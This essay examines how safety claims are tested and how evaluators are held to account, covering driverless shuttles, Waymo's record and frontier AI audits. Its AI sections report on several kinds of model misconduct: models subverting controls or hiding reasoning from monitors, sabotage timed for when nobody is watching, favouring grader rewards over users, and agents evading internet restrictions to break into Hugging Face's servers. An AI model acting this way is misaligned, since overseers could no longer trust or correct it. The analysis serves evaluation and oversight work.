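If no single method is enough, evaluators can use several. Suppose a track test and a simulation each miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If they miss faults independently, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time (10% of 10%).

Now suppose that both rely on the developer's list of pedestrian types, which leaves out people in wheelchairs, and that 5% of dangerous faults affect only people missing from the list. Neither check can find those faults. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining faults. The chance that both miss a fault is then

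0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent checks. A third check based on the same list would reduce it only to 5.0%. A cruder check that misses 30% of faults but doesn't use the list, such as a week of watching real streets, would reduce it to 1.6%. A developer with money for one more check should therefore usually buy a different kind, even if it is less accurate.

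Separate teams don't guarantee independent errors either. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without consulting one another, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard.

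### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil and gas installation after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The developer divides the main claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, gives evidence for each, and states its assumptions.

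The top claim for the shuttle might be that it brakes for at least 99% of crossing pedestrians on one city route in dry daylight.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | A fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects pedestrians in time | 299 clean track crossings | To the sensors, the dummies look like people | The camera misses people in grey coats |
| It stops once it has detected someone | 6,000 simulated crossings, with the simulation validated on the track | The tyres are in good condition | The tyres wear out before the yearly service |
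| It stays in the depot in rain and after dark | An audit of the trip logs | The rain sensor works | The logs include trips in drizzle |
| The street version of the software is the one tested | A comparison of the two copies | Nobody can change it remotely | The developer sent out an update the night after the tests |

Laying out the argument like this makes it easier to see how many claims must all be true. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims, and the doubts about them are unrelated, they should be only about 81% sure that all four are true.

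The reviewer's main job is to look for defeating facts, which either show that the claim is false or remove a reason for believing it. The claim is false if the shuttle hits somebody at noon. If a remote operator did the braking during the 299 crossings, the software might still be excellent, but the tests would no longer be evidence of that.

A reviewer who reads the file from beginning to end mostly sees what the developer chose to include. The reviewer would do better to suppose, before opening it, that the shuttle has just run someone over on a dry afternoon, and to list the ways that could have happened. The reviewer can then check whether the file addresses each one and test those it doesn't.

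### The UN's method for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, including a shared way to validate the vehicles, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) dates the adoption to 24 June. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft took roughly ten years and emphasises the safety case over a single performance figure.

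The rules require several kinds of evidence, which regulators call pillars. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and fixing dangers throughout the vehicle's life. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that this system is subject to audit, and that the manufacturer must show that its test methods are credible and report serious occurrences once the vehicles are in service.

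Tests, simulations, audits and field data are most useful when each is used to check the others. Track tests can expose errors in the simulation. A few weeks of driving on real roads may reveal a situation that neither the track tests nor the simulation included, such as a pedestrian walking backwards across the street while filming. An auditor can then check whether the engineers added that situation to the simulation.

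In-service monitoring tests the whole safety case, provided the developer has made a prediction. Suppose the shuttle's safety case predicts one emergency stop within a metre of a pedestrian for every 10,000 crossings. After 50,000 crossings, there should have been about five such stops. If there have been 20, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. Some assumption in the case is probably wrong, and the city can find that out without anyone being hurt.

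The manufacturer still produces most of the evidence, and an error in its list of scenarios could affect the simulation, the track tests and the safety case together. The rules also leave a lot to judgement. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This suits a product that must handle widely varying traffic, but an authority without its own specialists will struggle to reject a well-written safety case.

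The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motor racing, welcomed the rules. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), it called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published more field data than any other developer of automated vehicles. Its listed mileages for five US areas add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about three crashes instead of 58, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

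Waymo produces these figures itself, but it publishes its data and methods and invites others to use them. It times its updates to match the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. A serious crash would be hard to hide because it would usually involve police, witnesses and an insurance claim. The figures for human drivers require more judgement. Drivers don't report every minor crash, so somebody has to estimate how many are missing. The human figures also include older cars and drunk drivers, while Waymo's cars are new and well maintained.

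Two other sources had more outside involvement. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo employees wrote the study, but it was peer-reviewed. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury and 88% fewer for property damage, according to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Claims data don't depend on crashes being reported to the police, and Swiss Re has a financial interest in not underestimating risk. But because Waymo took part in all of this work, agreement between the studies is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be.

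Results for single cities are also less certain than the totals. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reports a statistically significant 86% reduction in crashes with injuries, compared with human drivers, over more than 5.4 million miles. But it estimates that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none.

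There is still too little evidence on deaths to show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, although the large fall in serious injuries suggests they may well do so. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes, both after another vehicle ran into one of them. Even if there were no more by June 2026, two fatal crashes in 271 million miles give an upper bound of about 2.3 per 100 million miles (6.3 divided by the distance). That is about twice the national death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which also includes motorways.

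Hawkins (2026), reporting on an earlier update covering 170 million miles, notes that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. One reason to agree is that crash rates don't include dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then counted 19 illegal passes of its buses, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. The buses' cameras had recorded these passes, so the evidence came from people with no stake in Waymo. Waymo recalled the software in December.

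In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. This may be true, but the model assumes that the human driver would have been going as fast as the car before braking. A reviewer should ask whether a careful person would have driven past a school at 17 miles per hour at drop-off time.

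### Testing named claims at an AI company

Automated driving has a unit of exposure, the mile, and an obvious measure of failure. AI developers' safety claims are often vaguer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when a company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposed organising outside evaluation around specific claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) then listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to keep building frontier AI safely. All four concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control. The table pairs each claim with relevant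 evidence and a fact that would defeat it.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | A fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, scoring rules, and samples of what the model tried | A task that gave full marks for switching off a monitor |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards it | Staged tests and attempts to provoke it | Signs that the model recognised the tests |
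| The model never attempted it in internal use | Random samples of logs, and incident records | One real attempt |
| People would detect the reasoning behind it | Planted examples that the monitors have to find | A model that subverts controls while its working notes look innocent |

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will assess claims much like these in two stages. For the first stage, according to OpenAI's announcement (quoted by Mowshowitz), Apollo will see selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, records of interventions, and behaviour that the monitors flagged.

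The third claim is the hardest to verify. If Apollo draws 30,000 random sessions from OpenAI's logs and finds no subversion, the true rate is probably below one in 10,000, by the rule of three. Across 10 million sessions, there could still be as many as 1,000 attempts, or 2,000 if Apollo's methods would recognise only half of all attempts. Sampling can therefore show that subversion is rare, but not that it never happens. OpenAI may also have trouble making the claim because in July its agents got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Whether that counts as subversion depends on the definition, which should be settled before anyone looks at the logs.

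The claims also depend on one another. If the fourth claim fails and people can't detect subversive reasoning, clean tests and clean logs are both much weaker evidence. Evidence from training is less exposed to this problem, because an evaluator can see that a scoring rule rewards cheating even if the model never wrote down that it was cheating. Apollo Research argues that assessments of training runs can be more effective at detecting scheming, and that third parties should be involved in them. Apollo also reports that its earlier work with OpenAI found that models can come to favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for as reinforcement learning goes on, a trend that a single test at the end would not show.

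### Which evidence bears on a risk report

A developer's risk report usually makes a broad claim, such as that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. There are three main ways to argue for this: the models can't cause one, they aren't inclined to, or the company's controls would stop them. Evidence for one of these often has no bearing on the others.

Tests of ability, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, bear on the first argument. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into that network, which was some evidence that it couldn't take over a hardened target. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so nobody can make that argument for it, and the case for its safety depends more on the other two. Safety evaluations of the kind Anthropic describes measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and bear on the second argument. METR's attacks on monitoring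 systems bear on the third. METR's judgement that a redaction was reasonable is relevant only to how well readers can check the report.

Multiplying rates that were measured separately can understate the risk. If a model attempts sabotage in one task in 1,000 and the monitors miss one attempt in ten, multiplying gives a rate of unnoticed sabotage of one task in 10,000. But a model clever enough to attempt sabotage may wait until nobody is watching. In the worst case, the monitors miss every attempt and the rate is one in 1,000.

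Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of every serious threat, that the test tasks stand in properly for the real danger, and that the testers brought out everything the model can do. They think many such assumptions can't be justified well at present, and that a developer that can't justify them should have to stop development. Hardly any frontier model would meet that rule. A milder rule would make the developer publish its assumptions and let an evaluator mark each one as supported, doubtful or untested.

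OpenAI has accepted part of the idea. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. This is a fair description of the difficulty, and also a reason to be cautious about how much risk such a document can justify.

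### When a conclusion expires

Every safety case describes a particular version of a product. Retesting the shuttle after a braking update is practical, since 299 crossings at 20 minutes each take about 100 hours, but nobody can drive another 275 million miles after each Waymo update. Waymo's record therefore comes from many versions of its software, and is better evidence about how the company produces new versions than about the newest one. If a company had released 30 versions without a bad one, the chance that the next is bad could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three.

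Brundage and colleagues say an AI audit can go out of date within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the conditions under which it remains valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The shuttle's certificate could lapse if the developer changes the braking software or a sensor, the city adds a stop outside a school, or the shuttle makes more than ten emergency stops in 50,000 crossings. Writing the conditions down beforehand matters because the developer can always find a reason to call the latest change minor.

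Some things need rechecking more often than others. Brundage and colleagues would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. Charnock and colleagues think embedded assessments should run continuously, so that evaluators can also test whether a company's fixes keep working. Until that is feasible, they would accept periodic reviews with follow-ups after important changes.

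All this depends on outsiders being able to tell when the product has changed, which they usually can't do for AI models. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check* (2026) that no outsider can confirm that the system in a safety assessment is the one they are using. Some software makers solve this by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the program, which changes if anyone alters the program. A city could compare the hash of the tested braking software with the hash of the copy in every shuttle. A customer who reaches an AI model over the internet has no copy to calculate a hash from, so an evaluator inside the company would have to make the comparison.

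### The risk of confirmation bias

Leveson, whose experiment with the 27 programs gave early evidence of shared errors, later became a leading critic of safety cases. She argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should instead start by trying to show how the system could cause an accident.

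The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in September 2006 supports the criticism. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had missed the danger when it prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so many years. BAE had left open more than 40% of the hazards it identified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the work without checking it properly.

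Defenders of safety cases reply that this was a bad safety case with a careless reviewer, and that a pile of test results without an argument would have been at least as easy to misread. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand. Some engineers have changed the form of the argument, using a method called eliminative argumentation. The developer lists reasons to doubt the claim, and confidence in the claim rises only as the developer rules them out. This is an improvement, although a developer can still leave the most worrying doubt off the list.

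Another remedy is to assign a reviewer to argue that the product is unsafe. Like the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment, this reviewer would probably be biased, but in the opposite direction from the developer, and would have a reason to look where the developer had not. The city would need a third person to decide between them, because a reviewer who has spent six months looking for reasons to reject the shuttle is no more likely to judge it fairly than the engineers who built it.

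## Who checks the evaluators

QinetiQ's careless review of the Nimrod's safety case became known only after the aircraft had exploded. Evaluators make mistakes, cut corners and occasionally invent results, and a city that reads a laboratory's report on its driverless shuttle can seldom tell when this has happened. There are four main ways to hold an evaluator to account. A higher body can accredit it before it starts work, inspect its finished work, or take away its right to practise, and people the evaluator has harmed can sue it.

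### Invented test data

In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, did more than a third of the toxicology testing in the United States. Makers of drugs and pesticides paid IBT to test their products on rats and mice, and regulators relied on its reports. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the FDA, found that IBT's records of a rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen didn't support its report. In some studies so many animals died that technicians quietly replaced them with new ones. US regulators later audited 867 of IBT's studies and found 618 of them (71%) invalid. A jury convicted three former IBT managers of fraud in 1983.

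The FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, in force since 1979. A laboratory must write a protocol before a study starts, make one scientist responsible for the study, sign and date the original readings, and keep the records and tissue samples so that an inspector can reconstruct the work. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, checks their work during the study.

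These rules make fraud more work, because someone who invents a rat's weight in week 30 must also invent matching feed records and tissue slides. But the quality assurance staff still work for the laboratory, and a perfectly documented study can address the wrong question. John Peterson Myers and colleagues (2009) complained that regulators favoured Good Laboratory Practice studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, even when the studies used insensitive methods.

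Some laboratories still invent data. In February 2024 the FDA warned makers of medical devices that it was seeing an increase in unreliable results from outside laboratories, some of them fabricated or copied from tests of other devices. That September it sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Technology Testing and an institute at Soochow University, over poor supervision and record-keeping. In May 2025 it announced that it would reject all study data from both until they had fixed the problems.

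A device maker would struggle to spot copied results, because it sees only its own report. The FDA receives reports on thousands of devices and can notice when reports on two different products contain identical numbers. An AI regulator could do the same only if evaluators sent it their full results and not just their conclusions.

### Accreditation and the PIP implants

Before accrediting a laboratory, assessors check its staff, equipment and procedures, and watch some of its tests. Many schemes also send it samples whose true values they know. This works well for finding laboratories that can't do the work, but poorly for finding capable ones that are careless. Hugh Hansen, Samuel Caudill and Joe Boone (1985) sent 13 American drug-testing laboratories urine samples disguised as those of ordinary patients. For samples that contained cocaine, the laboratories' error rates ranged from 0% to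 100%. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. Evaluations of AI models have much the same problem when a model can detect that it is being tested.

Europe relies on a form of accreditation for medical devices. A manufacturer picks and pays a private certifier, called a notified body, and national authorities decide which certifiers may do this work.

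The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to about 300,000 women around the world. From 2001 it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The inspectors did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. French regulators uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants had ruptured.

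A simple calculation might have exposed the fraud years earlier. Suppose a factory makes 80,000 implants a year with 0.3 litres of gel in each. It needs 24,000 litres, so if its invoices show only 5,000 litres of the approved gel, it must be filling most of the implants with something else. Women who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's purchase records would have revealed this kind of shortfall.

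In a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim because TÜV Rheinland had had no such evidence. In 2020, in a health insurer's case, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable for harm to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The company maintains that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it too.

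The 2017 ruling was a fair reading of the law at the time, but a certifier that needn't investigate until it has evidence of a problem will miss a competent fraud. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 2021, addresses this by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that a manufacturer's purchases of essential materials match its output.

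The regulation also tightened control of the certifiers. Experts from the European Commission and other member states help the national authority to assess a notified body before approving it. The authority must then monitor it every year and review a sample of its past assessments. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must declare any earlier application that it withdrew or that a notified body refused. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier, although manufacturers still choose and pay the one they use.

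Stricter approval left Europe with fewer evaluators of medical devices. There were about 80 of these notified bodies in 2012, but when the new rules took effect, only about 20 had qualified under them. In 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers several more years to move older devices to the new system. AI has so few evaluators that rejecting even two or three could leave some developers without one.

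### Inspecting finished audits

Inspectors can also review work that an evaluator did without knowing it would be checked. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, inspects the largest US audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. It picks some audits because they look risky and others at random. Its inspectors read the working papers, question the audit team, and concentrate on difficult areas such as how the auditor tested the client's revenue. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on audit firms for money.

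The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 46% in 2023, a rate senators had called atrocious, to 39% in 2024. At the Big Four firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. In these deficient audits, the auditor signed off without enough evidence, but the accounts may still be correct. The rates are probably higher than they would be in a random sample, because inspectors look for risky audits.

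There is good evidence that inspection makes auditors stricter. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States, while others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors who could face inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but Daniel Aobdia (2018) found a similar effect inside the United States, where auditors worked more hours on an audit after inspectors criticised it.

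The PCAOB's inspectors mostly review the auditor's file. They don't recount the client's stock, so they could miss a consistent set of false papers. Gujarat's back-checkers would have been harder to fool because they measured the pollution again. Inspection also depends on surprise. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and improved the files before the inspectors arrived. Some of the lists came from a former PCAOB employee whom the firm had hired. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's charges over this and over cheating in training exams.

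The PCAOB's position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate. The chair left that July at the request of the SEC, which appoints the board's members. The board began 2026 with new leadership and a budget about 9% smaller.

### Taking away the right to practise

In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner from auditing listed companies. It found that the firm had copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. More than 1,500 company filings contained the firm's work, and hundreds of clients suddenly needed a new auditor.

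A ban protects future clients, but only after somebody discovers the misconduct. A ban is also hard to use against an evaluator that nobody can replace. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms were big enough to audit most of the largest companies. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed not to put the firm on trial. Many observers thought this was partly because they feared reducing the four firms to three.

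The same would be true of an AI evaluator that worked for three of the five largest developers. A regulator needs milder penalties that it would use, such as barring the individuals responsible, forbidding the evaluator to take new clients for a year, or making it repeat the work at its own expense.

### Letting the injured sue

A lawsuit can uncover things that inspectors miss, because courts can question a company's staff and order it to hand over internal documents. In the civil trial in Munich over the Brumadinho dam, for instance, the court is examining what TÜV SÜD's engineers knew before they certified it. But a lawsuit usually starts only after the harm, and the claimant has to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make a merely careless auditor liable to a lender that had relied on the accounts, because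 an unlimited number of people might rely on them. Courts are more willing to find a duty when people have been physically injured, though this can take a long time to settle, as in the PIP cases.

Liability also deters an evaluator only up to the value of its assets. The laboratory that would lose $200,000 by reporting honestly has a 5% chance of exposure. If it has $2 million in assets, its expected loss from a lawsuit can't exceed $100,000, whether the shuttle injures one person or fifty. Compulsory insurance would help, except with AI accidents too large for any insurer to cover.

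### An auditor of auditors for AI

No one is currently legally required to do any of this for AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could discipline auditors, including by revoking their accreditation, and a government would have the final say over its standards. They hope a body outside government could keep up with the industry. They also want accreditation to have several tiers and specialities, so that a group could qualify to test cybersecurity without claiming expertise in biology.

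The proposal keeps this body separate from efforts to assess the quality of audits. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund independent studies of that quality and publish the results. These studies would be a useful second check, but AI companies shouldn't choose the researchers, for the same reasons they shouldn't choose their auditors. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the new body would probably oversee. They deserve credit for asking to be supervised, but somebody else should write the rules.

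The PCAOB has thousands of audits to sample from. There might be a few dozen frontier AI audits a year, so an equivalent body for AI could inspect every one if it could find enough specialists.

### Licensed private verifiers

Lawmakers have mostly taken up a different idea, in which developers hire private verifiers licensed by a government. Bills in California, Connecticut and Congress call these verifiers independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

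The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model if a private body had certified the model. A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption, which an injured person could try to rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care. AI Frontiers reported that the bill had failed, but the governor signed a much weaker version with neither provision, which became law on 9 September 2026.

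According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers. Developers don't have to use a verifier. A verifier may charge the developer market rates, as long as its pay doesn't depend on the result. If a model harms somebody, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

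A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, it bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and auditors who break the rules can be removed from the register. The ban on job negotiations is stricter than the checklist METR used, which covered only simultaneous employment.

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). According to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026), the department may approve up to five verifiers, each of which proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and a way to measure it. A developer can use a verifier's certificate as evidence only when a private party sues over an injury or damaged property, and only for the harms the certificate covers. The developer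 can't use it against the state's attorney general, or in any case where the developer misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required.

The federal bill is the only compulsory one of the three. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. Each would have to retain a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report first. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

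LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and pending in committee. If it passes, it would also limit the states. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names Illinois's audit law among the statutes the bill is meant to displace.

| Scheme | Who licenses the verifier | Who selects it | Legal protection | Who measures its errors |
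|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of auditors (proposal) | A nonprofit whose standards a government approves | Probably the developer, on standard terms that prevent shopping | Safe harbours for auditors who follow best practice | The nonprofit, and separately funded studies |
| California SB 813 (law) | Government Operations Agency | The developer, if it wants one | The audit is relevant evidence in court | Nobody has this specific task |
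| Connecticut pilot (law) | Department of Consumer Protection | The developer, if it wants one | The certificate is evidence in some private lawsuits | The department evaluates the pilot by the end of 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer, which must have one | The verifier is immune from most lawsuits | The Under Secretary can order a repeat assessment |

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest towards measuring errors. It would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which resembles a back-check, but it wouldn't require any. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they are, but it wouldn't have to count wrong verdicts. Connecticut's evaluation is due only 15 months after the pilot begins, which is probably too soon to learn whether the certified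 models were safe.

A wrong verdict would also be hard to define under the federal bill. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could disagree about both. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail this test, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This exception gives verifiers a reason to report faults, but it may also encourage them to recommend many fixes in case one covers a later failure.

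The bill would remove most of the threat of lawsuits against licensed verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it. Without some protection, few organisations could take on the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But the bill also protects careless verifiers. Capping damages and requiring insurance would keep some of the deterrent against carelessness.

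### Competing on skill or on leniency

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that governments know too little about frontier AI to test it themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that funding a government centre to run the tests wouldn't be enough because "the tests don't exist yet". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects a market for verification to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes, each building a track record. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, adds that the FRONTIER Act doesn't write a single testing method into law, so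 verifiers can improve theirs.

Industry groups in California called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and face consequences for misconduct, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Licensing auditors would address much of this complaint.

But because the developer is the buyer, verifiers may compete on leniency instead. New York State, for example, licenses private garages to test cars' exhaust emissions, and drivers choose among them. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

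The study is observational, but its size and the pattern of lost customers make leniency the most plausible explanation. New York also limited what garages could charge, which left them fewer ways to compete besides leniency. AI verifiers could compete on price, but a lower price may mean less testing. Europe's notified bodies worked under similar incentives. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a dangerous hip implant, and one notified body told them it was on the manufacturer's side.

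Under Fathom's proposal, the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in the real world. This works for common harms, but when harms are rare, a verifier's record is weak evidence of its quality. Suppose a strict and a lenient verifier each certify 20 models. Each model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm within a year if the strict verifier passed it, and a 3% chance if the lenient one did. After a year, the strict verifier has an 82% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 54% chance, so both may well have clean records. Meanwhile, the lenient verifier will have found it easier to sell its services to developers.

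A licensing body could measure verifiers' errors sooner by planting faults for them to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

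A verifier that found all of 20 planted faults would probably miss fewer than 14% of similar ones. We would learn far more about the verifier from this test than from a year without a catastrophe. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and the verifier shouldn't know which assessments contain them, or it will take extra care with those, as the drug-testing laboratories did. Some of the systems should contain no planted fault, so that a verifier can't get a perfect score by reporting a fault every time.
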